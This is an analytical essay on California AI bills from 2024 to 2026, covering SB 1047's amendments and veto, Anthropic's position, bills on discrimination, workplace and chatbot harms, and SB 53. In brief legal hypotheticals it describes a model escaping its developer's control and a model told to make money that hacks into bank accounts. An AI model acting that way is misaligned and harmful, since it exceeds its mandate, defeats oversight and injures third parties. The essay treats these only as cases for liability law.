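The amendments also listed factors for courts to weigh in deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care: the quality of its safety plan, whether it followed the plan, how the plan compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously it had investigated the risks. These factors were "relevant but not conclusive," so a developer with an excellent plan could still lose in court. In the June version, similar factors had appeared only as guidance for a state office that would draft jury instructions.

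The table sets out the main changes beside the requests that preceded them.

| Term | July text | Final text | Who had asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard for developers | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable care | Anthropic wanted courts to judge "reasonable care" after a catastrophe, partly by the quality of the safety plan |
| False certification | Perjury | Existing law on false documents | Anthropic and the Chamber of Progress |
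| Civil penalty | Possible without harm | Usually requires injury, property loss or an imminent threat | Anthropic |
| Court orders | Could include deleting the model | General injunctions, before or after harm | Anthropic wanted developers to secure a model instead of deleting it, and fewer suits before harm |
| Oversight | New Frontier Model Division | Existing Government Operations Agency, with a new board | Anthropic |
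| Uniform prices for computing power and models | Required | Removed | Anthropic, along with startups and larger companies |

### Anthropic's letters

In July, Anthropic told Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Appropriations Committee, in a letter that it would not support the bill as it stood but would do so if Wiener made a long list of changes. Its main proposal was to replace "pre-harm enforcement" with deterrence. Every company that spent more than $100 million on training a model would publish a safety plan, but the state would not decide what went into it. The state would step in before harm occurred only if a company failed to publish or follow its plan, lied about it, or created an imminent catastrophic risk. If a poor plan materially contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability, even if someone else had misused the model.

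The company argued that nobody yet knew enough about AI safety to write detailed rules. Its leaders had spent months drafting its own safety policy but still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product. It said a state agency with no experience building frontier models might demand measures that did not work.

Anthropic also argued that developers should share responsibility for what criminals do with their models. A laptop maker has no realistic way to stop a terrorist from using its product to plan an attack, but an AI developer can in principle train a model not to help. Anthropic therefore thought developers had a duty to investigate catastrophic misuse and take reasonable steps to prevent it.

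So Anthropic, which SB 1047 would have regulated, was asking for the liability for downstream misuse that the California Chamber of Commerce had attacked since June. But it wanted that liability largely in place of early penalties, a poor trade when the harm could exceed everything a company owns. In its letter, it recommended deterrence partly because people who doubted catastrophic risks could skip precautions "at their own peril," but the public would bear most of that peril. In the earlier example, a developer with $10 billion in assets could pay for only a tenth of a $100 billion disaster.

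The Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024) reports Wiener's statement that the amendments took Anthropic's concerns into account. Comparing the company's letter with the amendments supports him, but he did not accept all of its requests. The final bill still required cloud companies to identify large customers, gave developers 72 hours to report a safety incident rather than the 15 days Anthropic wanted, and kept a catch-all category of critical harm that the company considered vague. It also let the state collect a penalty after a single injury, whereas Anthropic's proposal on liability concerned catastrophes.

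The final bill may have been easier on developers than Anthropic's proposal in one respect. Anthropic accepted that the state could act against a company that failed to publish or follow its safety plan, even if no one was harmed. Under the final text, the state could seek an injunction against such a company but usually could not collect a penalty. Anthropic did not specify which remedies it had in mind, but if they included penalties, its proposal would have given the developer in the skipped-test case a stronger financial reason to follow its own safety plan.

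On August 21, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the bill was now about halfway between the original and the version the company had suggested. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but that the company was not certain. He listed the link between liability and safety plans among the main benefits, because it gave companies a reason to write plans that worked. He was still concerned that the attorney general could seek injunctions before any harm occurred. Amodei also blamed the bill's proponents for much of the opposition, saying they had been too slow to remove burdens that did little to prevent catastrophes.

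### Opposition after the amendments

Others besides Anthropic opposed the perjury clause. *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, by the industry group Chamber of Progress, warned that perjury carries up to four years in prison and that the threat would drive developers out of the state. Removing the clause deprived opponents of an effective argument, and supporters gave up little because lying to a public agency would remain illegal.

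Most of the other opponents wanted to stop the bill altogether. Shortly before the amendments, Kevin McKinley, Meta's state policy manager, told members of the Los Angeles Times editorial board that SB 1047 was "actually a really hard bill to red line and fix." The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert*, which a business coalition sent to legislators after the amendments, said that "no amount of fine-tuning or clarification can fix" the bill. The coalition acknowledged the changes on perjury and on the timing of requirements around training, but still warned of "untenable liability risks" and repeated the Chamber's comparison with engine designers.

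The coalition also objected to the new standard. It asked whether releasing a model could ever be reasonable if the developer cannot rule out every future misuse. Under ordinary negligence law it often can be, because the law does not expect anyone to eliminate every risk, and the bill likewise prohibited only unreasonable risks. By late August, the Chamber was therefore objecting to a standard that already applies to most other businesses, and it is hard to imagine a liability clause that it would have accepted.

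The coalition had a better argument about modified models. In its example, a company releases a model, and a stranger then trains it further on data about biological weapons. Calvin replied that the first developer would be liable only if its model had materially helped the wrongdoer, as under ordinary tort law. But proving how much a model helped could be difficult, and anyone who spent less than $10 million on further training had no duties under the bill.

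The drafting made matters worse because the definition of a "covered model derivative", read literally, included a retrained copy only if the retraining had cost *more* than $10 million. Consumer Watchdog's *CA AI Bills Get Watered Down As They Move to Senate Floor* assumed the opposite, that the original developer would be liable for the cheaper modifications. The drafters probably intended that, but a court would have had to decide the question.

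Some Democrats in Congress also remained opposed. Eight members from California, including Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, had written to Newsom on August 15 urging a veto. Four days later, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) published a follow-up letter to the Assembly speaker, Robert Rivas. It credited the amendments with adding flexibility and clarity but said "substantial problems" remained with how the bill was built.

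Business pressure probably led Wiener to narrow the penalties, though the pressure that shaped the text came mostly from one company that was willing to negotiate. The rest of the industry gave him almost nothing in return. He may still have won votes from legislators who wanted him to compromise. Christian Grose, a political scientist at the University of Southern California, told the Los Angeles Times that some of the changes might make the bill more likely to pass.

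### How supporters judged the weaker bill

Calvin wrote that the new penalty rule narrowed liability "in a manner that still protects public safety." As a sponsor's lawyer, he had an interest in defending the deal, but it did strengthen the bill in some ways. The amended bill required developers to publish their safety plans and auditors to follow binding rules, and it let the state penalize auditors who lied.

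The amendments also tightened an exception for harm from publicly accessible information, which had troubled the privacy committee's staff in June. The exception now applied only if an ordinary person could reasonably find the information without the model. Calvin gave the example of a model that combined obscure virology papers into instructions for a biological weapon. Its developer could no longer escape responsibility by showing that each paper was public.

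Economic Security California Action gave up more than the other sponsors because the amendments removed the pricing rules that addressed its concerns about market power, but it remained a sponsor. The amendments kept CalCompute, the public computing cluster, which the group named alongside "basic safety guardrails" in *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024).

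Consumer Watchdog complained that the bill had come out of committee "with a little less teeth," but it considered the basic framework intact and continued to support the bill. It mistakenly told readers that the attorney general could now seek an injunction only after a catastrophic event, when the state could also seek one beforehand. The group had a long record of defending private lawsuits, yet it backed a bill with no private right of action and, as it understood the text, almost no enforcement before a disaster. It argued that developers could already be sued under ordinary tort law and that the bill might help them avoid such suits by making their systems safer.

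Some of the scientists who supported the bill had thought it modest even before the amendments. On August 7, in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) called SB 1047 "the bare minimum for effective regulation," noting that it did not require a license or government permission to train a model. A week later, amendments removed most of the bill's early penalties. Like Consumer Watchdog, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of modern AI, preferred the weaker bill to no bill, and the sponsors still counted them among its supporters in September.

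### Unions, performers and women's groups

By the end of September the coalition was much broader than in the spring. The fullest list of supporters is in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. Besides SEIU, the Iron Workers and the Latino Community Foundation, which had appeared earlier, the list includes SAG-AFTRA, the food and retail workers' union UFCW, the California Federation of Labor Unions, the National Organization for Women and Parents Together. It also includes more than 180 artists, over 120 employees of frontier AI companies and more than 70 academic researchers.

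The sponsors slightly overstated the bill's support in places. For example, they reported that Anthropic considered the bill "good on balance" but left out the company's uncertainty. But the big organizations on the list had their own members and lobbyists, and their support gave the campaign a reach that AI safety groups lacked.

There is little sign that narrowing the liability terms attracted these endorsements, though they came afterward. A simpler explanation is that once the bill was on its way to Newsom, the sponsors could ask sympathetic groups for a single letter to him, which takes far less effort than following a bill through months of amendments. The National Organization for Women's *Hollywood A-listers are joining the fight over a California AI bill* describes one such letter from more than 120 actors and producers, including J. J. Abrams and Shonda Rhimes. SAG-AFTRA and the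 National Organization for Women sent similar letters.

The sponsors also had a reason to look beyond their usual allies. In July, Fortune (2024) reported that Garry Tan, the head of the startup investor Y Combinator, had dismissed a list of the bill's supporters as "EA just doing EA things," referring to effective altruism, a movement whose donors fund much of the work on catastrophic AI risk. Tan would have found it harder to dismiss a union of grocery workers that way.

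The new supporters' aims are harder to establish, because the sponsors' list gives no reasons for the unions' positions. SAG-AFTRA had gone on strike a year earlier partly over digital copies of its members, so it may have hoped to protect jobs, but SB 1047 gave performers no rights over their likenesses and put no limits on replacing workers. The union's members stood to gain mainly as members of the public, or by getting some check on companies they already distrusted.

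On September 19, a voice actors' association and a fellow at an AI policy group sent Newsom a letter asking him to sign SB 1047 and a separate bill on training data transparency. They cited fake political advertisements, falling public trust in AI and the industry's failure to regulate itself, and they praised both bills as products of compromise. They did not mention jobs, mass casualties or lawsuits, even though the association represented people whose voices AI can copy.

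The sponsors also gave different reasons in their statements after the veto. Calvin warned that catastrophic threats might appear quickly. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice spoke of young people living with the consequences of attacks on the power grid or the financial system. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action blamed a rich and powerful industry that wanted to avoid regulation, and said that voters did not trust companies to put safety first. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, had said in The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) that he supported the bill partly for its whistleblower protections.

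Supporters who feared catastrophe and those who distrusted large companies both asked Newsom to sign the bill. Neither the voice actors nor the sponsors asked for a stronger right to damages. Similarly, in the spring, TechEquity and Consumer Watchdog had supported SB 1047 without getting the private right of action they favored elsewhere. Such groups may still have cared about lawsuits, but by September nobody could amend the bill, so a letter asking for more liability would have been pointless.

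### Critics outside the industry

A common criticism of SB 1047 was that it dealt with remote disasters while AI was already harming people. The Los Angeles Times reported that unnamed critics thought privacy and misinformation were more urgent, and added that other bills covered those subjects. California legislators had about 50 AI bills before them in 2024, so SB 1047 did not prevent them from also working on everyday harms.

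Calvin answered a related complaint, that only people who believed in killer robots could support the bill. He told KQED that nobody needed to find such scenarios plausible, because AI could also help hackers or hostile states bring down critical infrastructure. That reply may satisfy someone who doubts that AI could escape human control, but it does less to address worries about biased hiring programs, which are a different problem from cyberattacks on the power grid.

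Not all academic opponents wanted more attention to present harms. Russell Wald, deputy director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, said the amendments seemed "more about optics than substance." He thought they appeased a couple of leading AI companies and ignored the concerns of universities and open-source developers. His main concern was who would bear the burden of the rules, and he did not ask for protections against discrimination or privacy violations instead.

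Consumer Watchdog supported the bill but also passed on a criticism from the left. It said some people considered Wiener too close to the technology industry, partly because SB 1047 largely let companies report on their own safety practices. On this view, the bill was too weak regardless of which harms it covered.

The major civil-rights organizations were still missing from the sponsors' September list of supporters, which included neither the NAACP nor the American Civil Liberties Union. Neither had appeared in the spring either. The list is incomplete, ending with unnamed "non-profit organizations, and more," but it names the Latino Community Foundation and several small startups, and the sponsors would surely have named the NAACP if it had supported the bill. The groups' silence is not evidence that they opposed it. Civil-rights groups had a more direct interest in AB 2930, the bill against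 algorithmic discrimination, which also emerged from the committee stage much narrower on the day the Appropriations Committee amended SB 1047.

### The votes, the polls and the veto

The Assembly passed SB 1047 on August 28. *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, gives the vote as 49–15, but the bill's recorded history gives it as 48–16. The Senate agreed to the Assembly's changes the next day by 29 votes to 9, according to the office's *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*.

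Senate votes against the bill rose from one in May to nine, even though amendments had weakened its liability terms. Industry had intensified its campaign in the meantime, and more senators might have voted no without the amendments.

Supporters also claimed the public's backing. The campaign site *Urge Governor Newsom to sign SB1047 into law* advertised polls showing support in both parties, and the sponsors' September release counted "77% of California voters" as part of their coalition. The release omits the pollster's name, who paid for the poll and the question asked. Few voters had read the bill, so the figure's value as evidence of support for it depends on how the pollster described it. The figure is weak evidence of support for the bill's liability terms, because someone who wants companies to test dangerous models may be less sure that a developer should pay when a criminal misuses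 one.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, objecting mainly that the bill selected models by their cost and computing power (Office of the Governor of California, *SB 1047 Veto Message*, 2024). He did not give liability as a reason. He asked whether regulation should depend on those measures or on a system's actual risks. He also warned that a law limited to the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security," because smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous or more so.

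This objection implied a different and perhaps broader bill. If small models can be as dangerous as large ones, a law based on actual risk might cover developers that SB 1047 did not, and some of them would have less money to pay damages. Wiener complained that the veto message criticized the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far.

The Chamber had already made the argument about thresholds in its floor alert, where it said that the bill confused size with risk and would leave cheaper, more efficient models unchecked. Newsom publicly adopted this objection from the coalition's many, but not the one about "untenable liability risks." He may have found the liability argument persuasive in private and omitted it because a governor has little to gain from telling voters that a bill would make technology companies pay too much. But the public record does not support the claim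 that liability caused the veto.

It also suggests that Wiener's concessions did not address the governor's objections. In August he had reduced penalties and changed the standard of care but kept the thresholds of 10^26 calculations and $100 million. After the veto, he said that he would have welcomed the governor's objections while the bill could still be changed, and that he looked forward to working with Newsom's new AI safety working group the following year.

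## Bills on everyday AI harms, 2024 to 2026

In 2024 the California legislature considered both SB 1047 and a bill on software that discriminates against job applicants, tenants and borrowers. Only SB 1047 passed both houses. A successor to the discrimination bill stalled in 2025 and died in 2026. Some researchers who study biased software think that legislators and AI policy groups paid too much attention to catastrophic risks in these years. If they are right, supporters of the two kinds of bill were competing for attention, even though they rarely opposed each other's bills.

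The table covers the main bills from the same sessions on everyday harms. Most would have applied to businesses that use AI as well as those that build it.

| Bill | Author or sponsor | Possible defendants | Possible plaintiffs | Grounds | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB 2930 (2024) | Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, with no outside sponsor | Developers and users of decision software | State agencies and public prosecutors | Discrimination, missing bias assessments or notices | Shelved August 2024 |
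| AB 1018 (2025–26) | SEIU California and TechEquity | Developers and users of decision software | State agencies and public prosecutors | Missing evaluations, notices or appeals | Died in the Senate, August 2026 |
| SB 7 (2025) | California Federation of Labor Unions | Employers | State officials; workers too in early versions | Firing or disciplining people by software alone, missing notices | Vetoed October 2025; a new version, SB 947, became law in 2026 |
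| SB 243 (2025) | Senator Steve Padilla | Operators of companion chatbots | Anyone injured by a violation | Missing disclosures or safeguards against suicide | Law |
| AB 316 (2025) | Assemblymember Maggy Krell | Anyone who develops, modifies or uses AI | Anyone with an existing claim | No new grounds; removes one defense | Law |
| New York AI Act (2025) | Senator Kristen Gonzalez | Developers and users of high-risk AI | The attorney general; injured people too in the version introduced | Algorithmic discrimination, missing audits | Passed the Senate in June 2025 but got no Assembly vote that year |

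Of the six, only SB 243 became law with a new private right of action.

### AB 2930 and the right to sue

Bauer-Kahan's first bill on automated decisions, AB 331 of 2023, included a private right of action, but she left it out when she reintroduced the bill as AB 2930 the next year. In April 2024, 15 worker, consumer and civil-rights organizations asked her to restore it. Their letter, Consumer Reports' *AB 2930 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2024), argued that public attorneys lacked the resources to investigate everything the bill covered. The groups also wanted to remove a grace period that let companies avoid a suit by fixing the violation. They said a similar grace period in California's privacy law was the reason the state had brought only one enforcement action in four years.

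By July, 12 of the 15 groups fully supported the bill, having won several changes, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Automated decision tools* (2024). In April the bill had covered only software designed to be a "controlling factor" in a decision, and the groups feared that an employer could avoid it by having a person approve whatever the software recommended. The July version covered any software capable of altering the outcome. It also required businesses to explain their decisions and included a savings clause. But it still contained no private right of action and gave companies 45 days to fix a violation.

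If a landlord's screening program rejected Black applicants more often than white applicants with the same finances, a prosecutor could seek $25,000 for each discriminatory violation under the July version. The rejected applicants would get none of that money, but they would learn that a program had scored them and which factors had counted against them. That information could help them sue under California's existing discrimination laws, which let individuals recover damages.

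The groups therefore accepted much the same compromise as TechEquity and Consumer Watchdog had on SB 1047, supporting a bill that left enforcement to the state as long as it preserved existing claims. This time the groups had openly asked for the right to sue, but they supported the bill without it.

In August the Senate Appropriations Committee limited AB 2930 to employment. Bloomberg Government's *California AI Anti-Discrimination Bill Pared to Employment Acts* (2024) describes this as an attempt to reduce costs. According to Consumer Watchdog, the amended bill no longer applied to state and local agencies, and the attorney general could no longer enforce it. The groups had wanted the bill to keep covering housing, lending and health care. In April they had also asked Bauer-Kahan to limit its employment provisions to hiring and leave the management of existing employees to separate rules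 written with unions.

Bauer-Kahan withdrew the bill rather than accept the narrower version, KQED reported. It went to the inactive file about 15 minutes before the legislature adjourned on August 31, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Anti-Discrimination Job Bill Dropped by California Lawmakers* (2024).

### AB 1018 and two years of concessions

Bauer-Kahan tried again in 2025 with AB 1018, which SEIU California and TechEquity sponsored. The July 2025 version required developers to test decision software for accuracy and bias, and it gave people the right to opt out of automated decisions, correct errors and appeal. Public prosecutors, the Civil Rights Department and the Labor Commissioner could seek up to $25,000 per violation. If a company failed to hand over an assessment within 30 days of the attorney general's request, each further day of using the software counted as another violation.

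The bill again had no private right of action. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Automated decision systems* (2025) quotes a letter from a business coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber): "We appreciate the absence of a private right of action." But the coalition still opposed the bill. In April, CalChamber's *AB 1018 (Bauer-Kahan) Automated Decision Systems* (2025) had warned that the bill could expose small businesses to devastating liability, and in July the coalition also wanted the opt-out, the notices and the outside auditors removed. Bauer-Kahan agreed to drop the opt-out and the audits of businesses that only used the software, postpone audits of developers until 2030, and let fewer local prosecutors sue.

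AB 1018 would have given private plaintiffs no new claim, but it would still have helped them in suits under existing law. Under AB 2930, a company's compliance would have been irrelevant to suits under other laws. AB 1018 would instead have amended California's two main civil-rights statutes, which cover discrimination by businesses and by employers and landlords, to clarify how compliance or noncompliance would count in suits under them. This may help explain why Consumer Attorneys of California and the California Employment Lawyers Association supported the bill.

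In September 2025 Bauer-Kahan postponed the bill for a year. It returned in August 2026 in a much weaker form. The Orange County Business Council (OCBC) reports in *Automated decision systems legislation reactivated* (2026) that the new version removed the detailed impact assessments and outside audits. It mainly required developers to give their customers instructions and technical information. The rights to an explanation and to reconsideration generally applied only after an "adverse outcome," such as a refusal. OCBC called these changes meaningful improvements but still opposed the bill.

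The Senate amended AB 1018 again on August 28 and had it ready for a final vote two days later, according to GovBuddy's *AB 1018*. California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* records that the bill failed to pass by the end-of-session deadline and is dead. By then Bauer-Kahan had given up both the right to sue and the requirement to test for bias, which had been the bill's main purpose.

### Workplace algorithms

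SB 7, the "No Robo Bosses Act" by Senator Jerry McNerney, dealt only with employers. Early versions let workers, the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors sue, according to the California Legislature. Amendments in 2025 removed workers' rights to sue and to appeal a decision, and replaced a penalty for each violation with a flat amount. The final bill barred employers from relying solely on software to discipline or fire someone and required them to tell workers when they used it. It passed the Assembly 45–17 and the Senate 28–9, according to McNerney's office.

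Newsom vetoed the No Robo Bosses Act on October 13, 2025, after the unions had already lost its private right of action. Mintz's *Newsom Nixes No Robo Bosses Act* (2025) quotes his objection to "overly broad restrictions" and reports his view that forthcoming privacy regulations partly covered the subject. Ogletree, another law firm, reports that he also objected that the bill did not directly address misuse.

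The California Federation of Labor Unions also sponsored McNerney's next version, SB 947, which Newsom signed in September 2026 (Alajaji 2026, *Reflecting on Digital Rights Wins and Losses in Sacramento*). It keeps the ban on firing or disciplining people solely on the basis of software, which no other state has (Tobey, Carr and Atleson 2026, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*). An employer that relies primarily on software must have a person corroborate the result.

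### Chatbots and the autonomy defense

Newsom signed two bills on the day he vetoed SB 7, and both made it easier for injured people to sue. SB 243 regulates companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner. Operators must tell users that the chatbot is a machine when this might not be obvious, and must have a procedure for responding to suicidal users. When they know a user is a minor, they must also take measures against sexual content and regularly remind the user to take a break. A person injured by a violation can sue for an injunction and for the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation.

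The family of a teenager who died by suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot could therefore sue under SB 243 for their actual losses, but they would have to show that a breach of the law caused the injury. SB 1047 would not have helped them, because it was aimed at mass casualties and damage of at least $500 million. In September 2026 Newsom signed further laws that require companies to assess the risks of new chatbots before release and allow fines of up to $1 million per child.

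AB 316 bars a defendant who developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. It creates no duty and no penalty. In the earlier example, where a user tells a model to make money and it hacks into bank accounts, neither the user nor the developer could escape liability by saying that the model had acted on its own. They could still argue that they had been careful, that nobody could have foreseen the hacking or that someone else was at fault.

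AB 316 may have little practical effect, because California courts had not previously accepted an AI's autonomy as a general excuse. But the bill sets no minimum size for the model or the harm. It applies to both a faulty hiring program and a frontier model that brings down a power grid, so catastrophic-risk groups had as much reason to want it as consumer groups did.

### New York's AI Act

Senator Kristen Gonzalez's AI Act, S1169, resembled AB 2930. It covered "high-risk" systems used in decisions about matters such as jobs and education, required regular independent audits and let people choose to have a human review the decision. The attorney general would have enforced it. The version Gonzalez introduced in January 2025 also let an injured person sue for damages.

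The New York Senate passed both the AI Act and the RAISE Act on June 12, 2025. The Assembly passed the RAISE Act but never voted on the AI Act, according to TCAI's *As New York legislature adjourns, the RAISE Act awaits Gov. Hochul's signature* (2025). This is the closest a frontier bill came to taking another bill's place in either state, since the Assembly had room on its calendar for only one of them.

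More than half a dozen AI bills ran out of time that week. One, on labeling the origin of AI-generated content, came from Senator Andrew Gounardes, who also sponsored the RAISE Act. Two more of Gonzalez's bills, which would have made companies liable for misleading chatbots and for chatbots that pose as lawyers or other licensed professionals, did not get a final vote in the Senate. The RAISE Act was the exception in a crowded session, but the other bills' delay does not show whether it displaced any of them.

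### Which groups crossed over

The committee lists for California's two discrimination bills include almost none of the catastrophic-risk groups. The table compares those lists with the positions organizations took on SB 1047 at any stage.

| Organization | SB 1047 | AB 2930, July 2024 | AB 1018, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | Sponsor | – | – |
| Encode | Sponsor | – | – |
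| Future of Life Institute | Support | – | – |
| Economic Security California Action | Sponsor | Support | Support |
| TechEquity | Support | Support | Sponsor |
| SEIU California | Support | – | Sponsor |
| California Federation of Labor Unions | Support | – | Support |
| Oakland Privacy | Support if amended | – | Support |
| Consumer Attorneys of California | – | – | Support |
| Electronic Frontier Foundation | Support if amended | Oppose | – |
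| ACLU California Action | – | Oppose | – |

Unions and TechEquity supported the frontier bill as well as their own bills, while the groups most concerned with catastrophe neither supported nor opposed the discrimination bills, AB 2930 and AB 1018. Economic Security California Action was the only SB 1047 sponsor to support those two bills, and it had never been mainly an AI safety group.

Encode's absence is the most surprising, because its first campaign was against algorithmic risk scores for bail, and the July 2025 version of AB 1018 covered software used in pretrial release decisions. Absence from a list of supporters is weak evidence of a group's position, but Encode was absent in two consecutive years, and AB 1018 had nearly 60 registered supporters, so getting onto the list was evidently not hard.

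AB 2930 also divided the civil-liberties organizations. The Senate Judiciary Committee lists ACLU California Action and the Electronic Frontier Foundation as opponents, alongside Google, Kaiser Permanente and the insurance industry. It does not give their reasons and may have counted a request for amendments as opposition. Consumer Watchdog reported that privacy advocates had criticized the bill. It also reported that Workday, a human-resources software company that had circulated a confidential model bill among state legislators, appeared to have influenced an early draft. The California Privacy Protection Agency hesitated to support AB 2930 because the bill's prospects were uncertain. The agency also sought enforcement powers and stronger language on risk assessments.

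The ACLU opposed AB 2930, the discrimination bill, so it was not silent on SB 1047 because it was saving its support for that bill, although opposing AB 2930 would also have taken staff time. A year later, neither the ACLU nor the Electronic Frontier Foundation was listed as supporting or opposing AB 1018.

### Did the frontier bills get in the way?

Alex Hanna of the Distributed AI Research Institute, a nonprofit founded by former Google researchers, said in a KQED story published after the 2024 session that SB 1047 "got the most noise for God knows what reason." She thought legislators had focused too much on existential risk, and she wanted a ban on facial recognition in criminal investigations instead. A year later, Inioluwa Deborah Raji, a Berkeley researcher who audits algorithms for discrimination, said she was disappointed that AB 1018 "isn't the priority for AI policy folks at this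 time," according to LAist's *Why California backed off again from ambitious AI regulation*.

Both were talking about attention, and neither claimed that a frontier bill had cost AB 2930 or AB 1018 the votes it needed. Raji also blamed corporate influence for the delay. Samantha Gordon's organization, TechEquity, lobbied for both discrimination bills. She had reason to resent SB 1047 but called its passage important progress. She blamed opponents for AB 1018's postponement, saying that more lobbyists had tried to kill it in its final week than she had seen for any other AI bill.

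Bauer-Kahan and Wiener behaved like allies. She chaired the committee that heard SB 53, his second frontier bill, and a CalMatters transcript shows Wiener thanking her and accepting the committee's amendments. He voted for her bill AB 1018 in July 2025, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *Automated decision systems* (2025). Bauer-Kahan announced a pause on AB 1018 on September 12, and CalMatters' *AB 1018* shows that it went to the inactive file the next day "at the request of Senator Wiener." This does not necessarily mean that he opposed the bill, because as a member of the Assembly she needed a senator to make the request for her.

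The timing also suggests that SB 1047 did not simply crowd out AB 331 and AB 2930. AB 331 died in the Assembly Appropriations Committee before Wiener introduced SB 1047. In 2024, the Senate cast its last vote on SB 1047 two days before AB 2930 ran out of time. The Assembly had approved AB 2930 by 50 votes to 14 that May, slightly more votes than SB 1047 received there in August, so many members were willing to vote for both.

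The discrimination bills regulated thousands of ordinary businesses and public bodies, which gave many organizations a reason to oppose them. KQED reported that nearly 100 companies opposed AB 2930, including Blue Shield, Pfizer and the dating company Bumble. AB 1018 had more than 70 opponents, including hospitals, insurers and the University of California. SB 1047 largely avoided this problem because it would have applied to a handful of developers, so hospitals had little reason to fight it.

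Cost was a related difficulty. The state's Judicial Council estimated that AB 1018 would cost up to $300 million a year, LAist reported, and warned that courts might have to stop using software that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. Legislative staff also expected the bill to cost state and local government hundreds of millions of dollars. These estimates are hard to reconcile with an earlier report by the state's technology department, which found that no state agency used high-risk automated systems. Appropriations committees still weigh such estimates, however, and cost was the reported reason for the cuts to AB 2930.

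Large technology companies opposed both kinds of bill. Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI lobbied against SB 1047 and also against AB 2930, the discrimination bill, even though it covered only software made or adapted for decisions about people. In 2025 Bauer-Kahan exempted generative AI models from AB 1018, a change LAist thought might spare the major AI companies, but opposition remained strong. Having the same opponents gave the two constituencies a reason to cooperate. It also meant that once the companies had defeated one bill, their lobbyists were free to work on the next.

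It is harder to tell whether SB 53 made Newsom less willing to sign AB 1018. Gordon said that supporters had paused AB 1018 partly to work with the governor, who had SB 53 to consider that autumn. Newsom may have been unwilling to sign two major AI bills that businesses opposed, and no public statement rules that out. But two weeks after signing SB 53, he signed SB 243 and AB 316, which both helped private plaintiffs. He was therefore still willing to sign AI bills, and he did not object to every form of private liability.

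Newsom's treatment of the unions also changed when they had political support to offer him. In 2026 labor leaders told him that his decisions on nine AI bills would affect their support if he ran for president. Johnson (2026), in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*, reports that the unions won seven of the nine, a year after he had vetoed several of their AI bills. The unions got these laws in September, the same month he signed SB 813, a bill from the frontier debate on independent auditors of AI. AB 1018 failed in the Senate and never reached him.

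## SB 53 in 2025: a frontier bill without new liability for harm

About a week after the legislature passed SB 53, Scott Wiener's second frontier AI bill, his office issued a press release, *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, to build support for it. According to the release, the bill "does not impose any new liability for harms caused by AI systems." Governor Newsom, who had vetoed SB 1047 a year earlier, signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025.

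The bill's successive versions support Wiener's statement. None of them would have given people hurt by a model, or the state on their behalf, a new claim for damages. Amendments removed outside audits and the largest civil penalty before SB 53 reached the governor, but both were meant to make companies keep their safety promises.

### From a statement of intent to a transparency law

Wiener introduced SB 53 on January 7, 2025, as a placeholder. The first version, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), is a single sentence declaring an intent to set safeguards for frontier models and build the state's capacity to use AI, possibly drawing on the findings of an expert group Newsom convened after the veto. The government-relations firm MultiState, in *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, describes the February version as largely a whistleblower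 bill.

By late March the bill had two parts, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The bill barred developers from punishing employees who reported a "critical risk," and it started the planning for CalCompute, the public computing cluster first proposed in SB 1047. A critical risk meant the death or serious injury of more than 100 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from causes such as a biological weapon or a model that escaped its developer's control. The bill let employees sue over retaliation but gave people injured by a model no new claim. The committee received no timely letters of opposition, and the Senate passed the bill 37–0 in May.

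Newsom's experts published their final report in June, and on July 8 Wiener expanded the bill to match it. Large developers would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and a report with each new model, and tell the attorney general about serious safety incidents within 15 days. The attorney general could seek a civil penalty for violations, but the bill left the amount blank.

A week later, Wiener agreed to fill in the amounts, require yearly independent audits from 2030, and lower the threshold for a catastrophe from 100 people to 50. The July analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), includes these amendments. The same draft has a savings clause providing that the new duties "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law."

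Wiener made the last changes on September 5. The Assembly passed the bill a week later, and the Senate agreed to the Assembly's amendments the next day.

### What the bill lost after July

The same committee's September analysis, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), lists 13 ways amendments had narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. One change lowered the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, but only for one kind of violation.

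The July amendments had set four ceilings on penalties. A developer could owe up to $10,000 for a violation that was neither knowing nor dangerous, $100,000 if it was one or the other, $1 million if it was both, and $10 million for a repeated violation that was both. The final law has a single ceiling of $1 million per violation, with the amount depending on severity.

A repeat offender therefore benefited greatly from the change, while a company that missed a deadline may be worse off. Under the July text, that company would have had 30 days to correct a first mistake before owing anything. In September, a business coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce complained that the new text had no such grace period and imposed "a $1 million fine for a possible paperwork error." The maximum penalty for a late report did rise from $10,000 to $1 million, but the coalition overstated the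 danger because the penalty has to reflect severity.

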